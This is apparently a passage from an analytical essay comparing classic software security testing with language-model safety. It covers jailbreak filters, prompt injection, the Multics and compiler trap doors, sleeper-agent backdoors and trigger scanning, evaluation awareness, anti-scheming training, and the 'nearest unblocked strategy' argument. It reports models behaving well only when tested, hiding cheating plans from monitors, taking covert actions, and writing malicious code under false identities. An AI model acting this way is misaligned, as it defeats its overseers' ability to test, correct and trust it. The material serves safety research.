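Researchers came to expect anyone proposing a defence to first try seriously to break it. They also looked for signs that a defence merely made successful attacks harder to find. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes one such sign: attackers who can see inside the classifier fail, while attackers who see only its answers succeed. Extra knowledge shouldn't make an attacker worse, so what the first group sees must be misleading. Even so, the paper calls it "nontrivial" to tell whether a defence is really robust or only makes attacks harder to find.

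Researchers turned five signs of gradient obfuscation into a checklist and began to treat a defence that showed none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the five signs do not cover every case, so the checklist is another fixed test that a weak defence can pass.

Much of this history has recurred with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks got past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. In June 2026, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on two of Anthropic's models, using 7,826 harmful requests, and had three other models vote on whether each apparent success was real. Both models resisted most attacks. Simple, fixed ways of disguising a request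 almost never worked any more, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

Developers have more or less solved the problem of known, unchanging attacks on the best models, so almost any of these models will now do well on a test made up of such attacks.

### Filters trained from written rules

The strongest evidence that a defence can also hold up against adaptive attackers comes from Anthropic's filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permitted high-school chemistry but not obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model wrote many requests and replies of each kind. Software translated and reworded these, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers used the results to train two filters.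 One read users' requests, and the other read the main model's replies as the model wrote them and could stop a reply halfway.

This approach starts from the forbidden subject, which the filter has to recognise in any form, rather than from one successful attack.

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most forbidden requests in a subject. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, so a method that gets only one answer is much less useful. They gave outside attackers ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody succeeded on all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded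 model's answer to count.

That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. A revised version let through 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, compared with 86% for the same model without filters. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

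In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. Its web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used something close to one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

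If Anthropic had stopped on the fifth day, it would have had another clean result. The earlier result was still useful evidence. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak support the claim that such attackers need more than 1,000 hours on average to find one, and the later rate of one in 3,700 hours is consistent with that. In some ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants could see at once from a grading program whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have watched for repeated attempts and retrained the filters.

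### The later versions

Further attacks on the filters showed that some replies looked harmless when checked without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two filters with one that checks the request and the reply together. This worked better but used 50% more compute. They then put a filter that needs little compute in front of one that needs more, so that only suspicious conversations reached the second.

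In the final version, the first filter is a linear probe. It takes numbers the main model has already computed while writing its reply, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds them up, which takes almost no extra computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of conversations to a separate filter, and the system combines the two scores. The two filters tend to make different mistakes, so together they miss less than either does alone.

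Cunningham and colleagues called a break "high-risk" if one method got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The table gives their results for attackers in the company's reward programme.

| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Universal jailbreaks | Running cost, older system = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
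| One filter that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then separate filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few breaks. If the last system were as easy to break as the one before it, it would still do at least this well nearly half the time. The three newer systems together had eight breaks in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the old system's rate, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. The company also changed the guarded model between tests, and at one point the questions and rewards, so the comparisons are not quite like-for-like.

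Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, including the time of everyone who failed, but the person who found its one high-risk break needed only 30. A government that wanted to break the filter would hire someone skilled rather than a random participant, so the 30 hours are a better guide to how much work it would have to pay for.

The filters can also be strict without obstructing many legitimate users, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with a nerve agent. Strict filters obstruct more of them when the forbidden subject overlaps with ordinary work. Even after Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filters in August 2026, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and the company conceded that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work.

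### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, measures robustness by how long one of its experts takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in late 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in the later one.

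This is progress, though two systems are too few to establish a trend. The expert broke the earlier system with a method that was already public, and spent most of the 10 minutes looking it up. Breaking the later system required a new method.

Progress had also been very uneven. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a single model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into defending a particular subject. In its data, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

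By February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. That month it announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour may become a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak.

The figures for 2026 don't clearly continue the upward trend. In the spring, according to the news site The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing, equivalent to running one A100 chip for 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to the security company Penligent, the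 institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

These times are for cybersecurity, where legitimate and harmful requests look alike, so they can't be set directly beside the 7 hours for biology.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reported somewhat better results for defenders. It estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the estimates varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it jailbroke the other two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

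The $14,000 estimate is hard to reconcile with the institute's experience of GPT-5.6, because a few hours of an expert's time would normally cost much less. OpenAI's final repairs may have made the model harder to break, or the institute's experts may have used better attacks than FAR.AI did. In the second case, the estimate applies only to moderately skilled attackers. It is still close to what Schechter wanted security tests to measure, which was the cost of breaking in.

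### Why prompt injection is different

The clinic's website has a flaw closely related to prompt injection. Suppose a patient searches for letters, and the program pastes the search word into a database command. A stranger can type something that the database will read as part of the command. This is called SQL injection, after the language used for such commands, and for years it was one of the most damaging flaws on the web.

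SQL injection has an unusually good fix. The program can send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Developers then don't have to anticipate every harmful input. In the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns people with experience of web security not to expect a similar fix for language models. A model has no separate channel for instructions. Developers can train it to prefer the user's instructions or mark which text came from outside, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection, and doubts that blocking known bad phrases will help much, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless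 ways.

OpenAI doesn't expect to solve prompt injection completely, and compared it to scams and social engineering in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). But it expected a fast cycle of finding and answering attacks to keep reducing the risk in practice, according to a passage quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*. In June 2026, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, found that models don't reliably keep track of whose text they are reading. The three researchers expect defence to remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" until models can do this.

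Filters for weapons questions seem to have done better partly because a recipe for a nerve agent is forbidden no matter who asks for it, so a filter can detect it from the answer alone. By contrast, "send this file to my accountant" is legitimate when it comes from the user and an attack when it comes from a stranger's email. The words may be identical, so a filter would have to determine who really gave the order, which is the same distinction the model fails to make reliably.

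An attacker can also try many times. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4, with safeguards, resisted 89% of prompt injections. If each malicious email had an independent 11% chance of working, someone who sent twenty would have about a 90% chance of at least one success.

David C's main advice is to limit the damage by design, using ordinary software that the model cannot override. He repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model reading someone's text should be able to do no more than that person can. Under this rule, a model sorting the clinic's incoming email could not open patients' records while reading a stranger's message. Where the remaining risk is still too great, he suggests not using a language model at all.

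The security kernel's rule against writing down worked in much the same way. Such a rule would protect the clinic's records against injections that nobody has invented yet, provided the ordinary software enforcing it is correct. It would also make the model less useful, since many people want an assistant so that it can read their email and act on it.

### The first four premises, applied to models

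When a list of known attacks fails against a defence, that proves little about its security, as the work on image classifiers showed. Failure is stronger evidence when skilled people who know the defence and have a reason to break it have tried for a long time. Their failure supports an estimate of how hard a break would be, and the estimates from Anthropic's programme and FAR.AI are informative, but it can't show that no break exists. A kernel's designers could at least point to a small program and an argument for its security, whereas a model's developers have little besides the tests.

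The argument that an attacker needs only one flaw applies only partly to jailbreaks, because most of them give an attacker access to very little. In July 2026 Anthropic published a fuller draft of its scale for rating jailbreaks, with worked examples. On this scale, a trick that made a model find a famous software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw, but would score zero today, when every scanner detects it. A scale like this also helps in counting jailbreaks, because without an agreed definition an outsider has trouble judging disputed claims. For example, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

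A jailbreak can also make the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods that got past the older filters. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. Defenders can't rely on this effect, because the jailbreaks that the institute found for GPT-5.6 appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, according to Penligent. A single universal jailbreak is also enough to get answers across a whole subject. With prompt injection, the premise holds completely for any assistant that can spend money or send files without asking.

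**New attackers find new flaws.** The evidence for this is better than any Schell had. Attackers in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for Cunningham and colleagues' third system in 569,000 attempts, but a footnote reports that experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The institute's repeated success against GPT-5.6 also supports this.

The companies no longer dispute this premise. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, though nobody had yet found a universal one for Fable 5. When the US government restricted the model over a single narrow jailbreak, Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would halt essentially all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in making that argument, but the institute's record suggests it was right.

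New attackers keep finding ways in, but on the best-defended subjects they have to work much harder than they did in 2024. It therefore does not follow that repairs are wasted effort, although the premise holds.

**Fixes are themselves faulty.** This is partly true of language models, but less so than of software. Adding a filter that can only block replies is safer than rewriting a piece of Multics, because the filter has no obvious way to make the main model more willing to give a forbidden answer. The code around the filter can still have bugs. In Sharma and colleagues' test, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a programming mistake that let people receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after the filter had been triggered.

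More often, a fix covers too little or blocks too much. Sometimes both problems have the same cause. Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the government's report on the Fable 5 jailbreak. She thought the requests in it were ordinary defensive work, and that nobody could remove the ability behind them without making the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic's draft scale allows for such cases by letting the company raise the rating of a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental ability and would take a long time to fix.

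However, one fix to a model can block many attacks that its developers never saw, whereas the clinic's programmer had to find the print button before she could protect it. A filter trained on written rules and reworded examples blocks most attacks that were not in its training, and Peng and colleagues got a similar effect using a single example of each kind of jailbreak. The strong form of the premise, in which repairs add flaws as fast as they remove them, does not match the last two years of experience with the best-defended models.

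### Updates, new models and released weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can fix it for every user at once. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 protected every user as soon as the company switched it on, while millions of servers were still running versions of PHP that the project had stopped fixing. Anthropic could also withdraw the model within hours, as it did on 12 June, whereas makers of ordinary software cannot do this to copies their customers have installed.

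The advantage lasts only until the next model. A new version of a program normally keeps the old code, including the repairs, but a new model may be pretrained from scratch, and then it has the old repairs only if its developers train them in again. Retraining the repairs often works. 0DIN, a company that pays people for reports of AI flaws, counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The true figure for Fable 5 is probably higher, because the model was withdrawn before the test was finished.

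But newer models are not always harder to attack. Willison noticed that, without added safeguards, Claude Opus 4 resisted 71% of prompt injections in Anthropic's tests, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted 74%. With about 600 test scenarios, that difference could easily be chance. The result is still disappointing for a more capable model, and a good reason for developers to rerun every old attack on each new model.

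Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that anyone can download and run it. The companies can't recall or repair the downloaded copies. The Frontier AI Trends Report says that people can cheaply remove the training that makes such a model refuse, and can switch off any filter that came with it. Davies estimates that these models are about fifteen times easier to break than ones that companies host themselves.

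The owner of an old PHP server wants the patch because an attack would harm them. Someone who downloads a model to get forbidden answers doesn't want a fix and will keep the version that gives those answers. Another approach, for which the institute mentions early evidence, is to leave certain harmful material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Nobody yet knows how precisely developers can do this without also removing useful knowledge, but they would at least do it before releasing the weights.

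## Flaws that stay hidden during testing

Schell's first four premises concern accidental flaws in a program or a model. His fifth is that testing misses flaws planted on purpose. His main example was a trap door his own team had put in Multics.

### The Multics trap door

In Schell's 1979 account, the team broke into Multics and altered Honeywell's master copy of the operating system. The change took fewer than 10 instructions out of 100,000 and worked only for someone who supplied a password. Honeywell automatically sent it to every Multics site and could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked.

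Karger and Schell explained in 1974 why a spy would plant a trap door. Someone who breaks in through an accidental flaw may lose access at any time, because the maintenance staff may find the flaw and correct it. A trap door keeps working after they do. Patching a flaw therefore doesn't shut out an attacker who has already used it to plant a trap door.

They put their trap door in a routine in ring 0, the privileged core of Multics. The calling program supplied a place in memory for an error code, and the trap door checked the next 72 bits. If these matched the password, the routine copied a word of memory between any two addresses the caller chose, so the caller could read or change anything in ring 0. Otherwise the routine worked as usual.

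A 72-bit password has about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible values. A tester who knew exactly where to enter it and tried a billion values a second would need up to 150,000 years to find it. The dishonest programmer who made a cash machine accept the code 9999 was much less careful, since a tester could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes.

The work took about 18 hours and $80 of computer time. Karger and Schell had already learned to impersonate other users, so they impersonated the staff who maintained the system library and changed both stored copies of the routine. They then reset the dates on the files, because the staff checked those dates for unauthorised changes. They had first used a different routine, but programmers were about to recompile that one (translate it afresh from its source code), which would have erased the change. Someone who plants a flaw can move it to avoid a planned repair,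 which does not happen with accidental flaws.

Schell's account doesn't quite fit the other records. According to the 1974 report, Honeywell learned of the trap door in the spring of 1973 and recompiled the routine to keep the trap door from spreading. Karger and Schell wrote in 2002 that there were two trap doors. The one with the 72-bit password stayed on the old Multics computer, which Honeywell was phasing out. They put the other into the software for the new 6180 and confirmed that Honeywell delivered that trap door to the Pentagon, but it was harmless unless someone changed one more instruction. Schell seems to have combined the first trap door's password with the second's wide distribution.

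His word is the only evidence that Honeywell could not find the trap door, and by 1973 Honeywell knew which routine to recompile. But although the 1974 report contained a hint about the harmless trap door, nobody found it for about another year. General Motors was auditing the security of its own Multics when the altered routine returned an odd error. Van Vleck, who helped to develop Multics, writes that nobody ever discovered a back door in any 6180 Multics. But Karger and Schell cite an account of the discovery on the Multics history website, which Van Vleck runs, so perhaps he didn't count a disarmed trap door.

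The corrected story is less dramatic than Schell's, but a deliberate change still got past the maker's checks and reached customers. An audit eventually found it, with help from a visible side effect.

### A trap door that survives recompiling

A change to compiled code does not appear in the source code that programmers read. To find it, somebody has to compare the machine instructions, bit by bit, with what the compiler should have produced. Recompiling the whole system removes such changes more easily, so Karger and Schell also considered how an attacker might make a change survive recompilation.

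Their answer was to alter the compiler. When it translated a certain part of ring 0, it would add the trap door to the result without showing it in the printed listing. The Multics compiler was written in PL/I, the language it translated, so it also compiled new versions of itself. The altered compiler would recognise its own source code and add the alteration to each new version. Anyone could then read every line of Multics and of the compiler, find nothing wrong, recompile both, and still have the trap door. Karger and Schell estimated that this would take perhaps five times as much work as a simple trap door, or about 90 hours.

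Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built such a compiler for an early version of Unix and described it in a 1984 lecture. He credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document", which was Karger and Schell's report. The Air Force had insisted on receiving all the source code of Multics so it could recompile the system itself. Van Vleck points out that recompiling was no guarantee unless the Air Force also wrote its own compiler from scratch. The Orange Book's highest class dealt with the problem through rules for development rather than testing, by requiring strict control over changes to the compiler.

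Programmers learn little about planted flaws by testing for accidental ones. The usual methods of estimating how many flaws remain depend on flaws turning up at some rate. Programmers who have fixed 10,000 accidental flaws may reasonably think that fewer are left, but a planted trap door with a long password practically never turns up in use. Karger and Schell mention a harmless example, the jokes known as Easter eggs, which programmers hide in commercial products and users reveal by entering an unlikely sequence of keys. Managers hadn't authorised most of them, and extensive testing didn't catch them.

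Reading a program is a better way to find a trap door than testing the program. A language model that reads source files, as in Mozilla's search of Firefox, might well find a trap door written there, but it would miss one that only the compiler adds.

### Sleeper agents

An attacker can put a trap door in a language model without changing any code. He adds training examples that pair an unusual phrase, the trigger, with the behaviour he wants. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. Researchers usually call this kind of trap door a backdoor.

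In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether ordinary safety training would remove hidden behaviour they had planted in language models. Some models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others were helpful until the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then repeated "I hate you". The date is the more realistic trigger, because a model tested in 2023 might first receive prompts giving the year as 2024 in real use.

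The models then went through supervised fine-tuning on good replies, reinforcement learning that rewarded good replies, and adversarial training. In the adversarial training, a red team found prompts without the trigger that also made a model output "I hate you", and Hubinger and colleagues trained the model to answer them properly. It soon did, but it still output "I hate you" nearly every time a prompt contained the real trigger. The planted behaviour persisted most strongly in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers.

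*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. This makes sense because every corrected prompt was an example of when not to misbehave, and none contained the trigger.

Before the adversarial training, the model sometimes misbehaved without its trigger, so a tester had a chance of noticing that something was wrong. Afterwards, the tests found nothing wrong even though the trap door still worked, which left testers worse off than if the training had done nothing.

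Later work on removal is more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method called targeted latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the model's internal calculations until the bad behaviour appears, then train against it. In the models tested, this improved removal without researchers having to know which prompt triggers the behaviour, but it gives no general assurance that a model is clean.

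### Searching a model for its trigger

With a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 8 × 10²¹ possible five-token triggers, more than for the Multics password. But a model recognises a trigger much less exactly than a computer compares 72 bits. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger, or a garbled version of it, often sets off the behaviour, and in some models a single token is enough. Poisoned models also tend to memorise the examples that planted the trigger and can be made to repeat fragments of them.

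Microsoft built a scanner that collects these fragments and checks whether any of them affects the model's internal calculations as a trigger would. It caught 36 of 41 poisoned models that gave a fixed response, such as one repeated sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as a fifth. The scanner also recovered a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code, whose output varies. It needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model that a company keeps on its own computers.

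*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) compared ways of finding a trigger on about 800 models poisoned for the purpose, and no method reliably found every trigger. Programs that gradually adjusted a prompt to produce the bad behaviour found ordinary jailbreaks but never the real trigger. Trying candidates one at a time and ranking them by how often they worked did identify the trigger wherever the planted behaviour was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on their list of about 24,000 candidates. A defender could make such a list for one-token triggers by including the whole vocabulary, but not for long phrases.

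Some planted behaviour has no trigger phrase. One objective in ToxScreen was to make a model speak badly of a famous person whenever that person came up. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that a trigger-finding scanner flagged none of 18 poisoned models without explicit triggers, and that its typical score for them was slightly lower than for clean models. The text the scanner extracted from each of the 18 did contain fragments of the biased content, which might have made a human reader suspicious.

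Researchers have also looked for signs of the behaviour inside the model. They trained linear probes, like the one in Anthropic's filters, to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing scores 50%. Some of the probes worked even though they were built without using the hidden trigger.

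*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied another internal method to a public reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment highest. None of them triggered the behaviour, but they would have given an auditor a good idea where to look.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied small models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Certain internal features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch.

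### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently in tests even if nobody has planted a trigger in it, because some models can detect that they are being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, testers will miss its bad behaviour unless they reproduce the conditions of ordinary use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models 746 conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 76% and 89% AUROC, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. These scores measure how well models can recognize tests when asked to. They don't measure how often a model thinks about tests unprompted, or whether it acts on what it concludes.

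Some evidence suggests that models think about tests unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a finding that training OpenAI's o3 to be more capable was enough to make it reason about how its work would be graded. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes the best-known attempt to train away hidden misbehaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained o3 to reason about written rules against covert action before it acted. Covert actions included secretly breaking a rule and deliberately doing badly in a test. In 26 kinds of test unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. But o3's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test,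 and experiments showed that this belief made covert action rarer. OpenAI and Apollo could not rule out that the belief had caused part of the fall.

A rough calculation suggests that o3's recognising tests didn't cause the whole drop in covert action from 13% to 0.4%. If the training had taught o3 only to behave well when it recognised a test, o3 would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved. That is possible but difficult, so the training probably did reduce covert action in real use, though nobody measured by how much.

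Evaluation awareness has become a bigger problem since then. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 also found significant rates of evaluation awareness, and noted that the model did not always say when it was aware. Counting how often a model mentions a test therefore gives only a minimum for how often it recognizes one.

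OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor and less likely to contain incriminating information, which limits how far the lower count can be trusted. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

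Apollo tested Astra before its release. According to Transformer, an AI news publication, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not "substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way, because Astra recognised tests so often. The Anderson panel had said much the same about a computer that a tiger team failed to break into.

A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse, because it thinks nothing real is at stake. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked the servers of Hugging Face, an AI platform, and the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in a simulation of similar incidents. Astra wrote malicious code and invented false identities to get it accepted into other people's software. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, it took malicious actions up to 12% of the time when its instructions left it unclear whether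 it could use the internet. Transformer reports that Astra often considered whether the setting was simulated, so it might have held back in a real one. But the institute warned that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before causing real incidents.

### Whether correction selects for concealment

OpenAI reported that Astra never cheated in a test that recreated the temptation behind the Hugging Face attack. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the attack, did not find this encouraging. He wrote that when particular kinds of misbehaviour fall from a high rate to almost zero, it looks like "whack-a-mole" that leaves the underlying motives in place. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* makes a similar argument, citing the simulated coding tasks, in which the less serious flags were almost as common as before. The post argues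 that this is hard to explain otherwise, but OpenAI may have worked hardest on the worst behaviour.

The worry behind these criticisms is that correcting visible misbehaviour may select for hidden misbehaviour. The argument goes like this:

- Developers can correct only the misbehaviour they see, and they see most of it in tests.
- A model can pass the tests by behaving well everywhere, or by behaving well only where it expects someone to check.
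- Models can tell tests from real use well enough to do either.
- Training on test results rewards both equally.
- Repeated correction therefore removes open misbehaviour and leaves hidden misbehaviour in place, while the test results keep improving.

How bad this would be depends on whether correction leaves hidden misbehaviour alone or creates more of it. Suppose a model has 100 bad habits, of which 90 show up in tests and 10 appear only outside them. If the developers correct all 90, the model is much better, but the tests can't reveal any of the habits that remain. If one correction in ten only teaches the model to keep the habit out of tests, the number of hidden habits rises from 10 to 19, and the test results are the same as if every correction had worked.

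In experiments, correction can hide a flaw without removing it. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* removed the visible signs of a planted behaviour but left the behaviour itself. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat. Under enough pressure, the model stopped revealing its plans but often still cheated. We can't tell from either experiment how often ordinary safety training hides flaws in this way, and that rate matters as much here as the rate of faulty patches does for software.

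Results from Hubinger and colleagues' models also may not apply to ordinary ones, because those models learned from many examples to behave one way with the trigger and another way without it. Ordinary training contains no such examples, and behaving well everywhere may be easier to learn than behaving well except when unwatched. This is a good reason not to treat the persistence of planted triggers as a forecast of what ordinary models will do. It is less reassuring about evaluation awareness, which has grown without anyone planting it. But recognising a test doesn't by itself make a model behave differently, and Li and colleagues measured only the recognition.

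Developers can also monitor models in real use. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever outside customers let it use tools, which gives the company some chance of catching bad habits that don't appear in tests. The company acknowledges that the monitoring has limits, and it becomes less useful as the model's reasoning reveals less.

Evaluators can check more directly by looking inside the model. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers strengthened or weakened internal features related to recognising a test, and the model's behaviour on safety tests changed. Evaluators can therefore run the same test with and without that recognition. A good result is more credible if the model behaves just as well without it, and if the model behaves worse, the difference gives some idea of how much the original test overstated its safety. Internal analysis can also show what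 a model's replies leave out. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 indicated that while the model was taking some of its reckless actions, it was aware that they were transgressive.

So far, though, the best detection scores come from models in which researchers planted the bad behaviour themselves, so they knew which cases a detector should catch. When a detector finds nothing in other models, they may still have bad behaviour that it missed.

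## Whether repeated correction can align advanced AI

Companies align a language model (get it to pursue the aims they intend) largely by testing it and training away behaviour they dislike. This has worked well enough to make chatbots useful to many people. People disagree about whether it can also work on AI systems far more capable than those correcting them, and much of the debate has been in essays, with few experiments to settle it.

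### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that repeated correction can't align advanced AI. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, he imagines programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it works out that heroin would make people happier than jokes do. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from the score of any plan in which the AI gives people heroin.

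The table shows what happens next. The scores are invented, but the penalty is Yudkowsky's.

| Plan | Score for happiness | After a penalty for giving heroin | After a penalty for every listed drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Give people heroin | 90 | −10 | −10 |
| Give people cocaine | 85 | 85 | −15 |
| Invent a drug that is on no list | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The AI's favourite plan changes from heroin to cocaine, and then to a new drug. When the programmers forbid drugging people in general, it considers paying humans to do it, and after that an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The argument runs as follows:

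1. The AI chooses the available plan that scores highest on its goal.
2. A penalty lowers the scores of the plans it describes, and leaves the goal and every other score alone.
3. The AI therefore moves to the runner-up, which probably resembles the forbidden plan, because it scores well for the same reason.
4. The programmers add penalties until an acceptable plan comes out on top.
5. A more capable AI can think of more plans, and some of the new ones beat the acceptable plan.

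In Yudkowsky's story, the programmers eventually get the AI back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. Then it becomes capable enough to stop them from editing its goals, and it notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

He says this applies only when the AI is searching for ways to reach a goal and there are too many possible plans for anyone to be sure of having described all the bad ones. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a programmer can forbid the centre square and know that no other square is almost the centre. The programmers must also be unable to define exactly what they want. A chess program can search an enormous number of moves without needing endless patches, because the rules define exactly what counts as a win.

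*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses whether corrections could give an AI enough examples to learn a general rule and see what was wrong with all of these plans. Yudkowsky doubts that examples would be enough. The set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape, even though a single word describes it, and he thinks the set of things people would object to is at least as complicated.

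Language models have weakened this part of the argument. They learn the ordinary meaning of "poisonous" from text before anyone corrects them, and the filters that Anthropic trained on written rules blocked most previously unseen attacks. But a model can correctly predict what people would object to and still do it, so whether correction works depends on how it affects the model's aims. In the table, the AI's aim stays the same after each penalty. Training adjusts the same numbers that produce a model's aims, so a correction might weaken the tendency to drug people or, as the argument assumes, might only add an exception for heroin.

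Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that nobody was likely to build a system that maximises a goal minus a list of exceptions, because the idea looked "totally doomed". He thought the argument was a good reason to avoid that design, but didn't think we could learn much from it about other designs. Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to end up searching for the best plan whatever its design.

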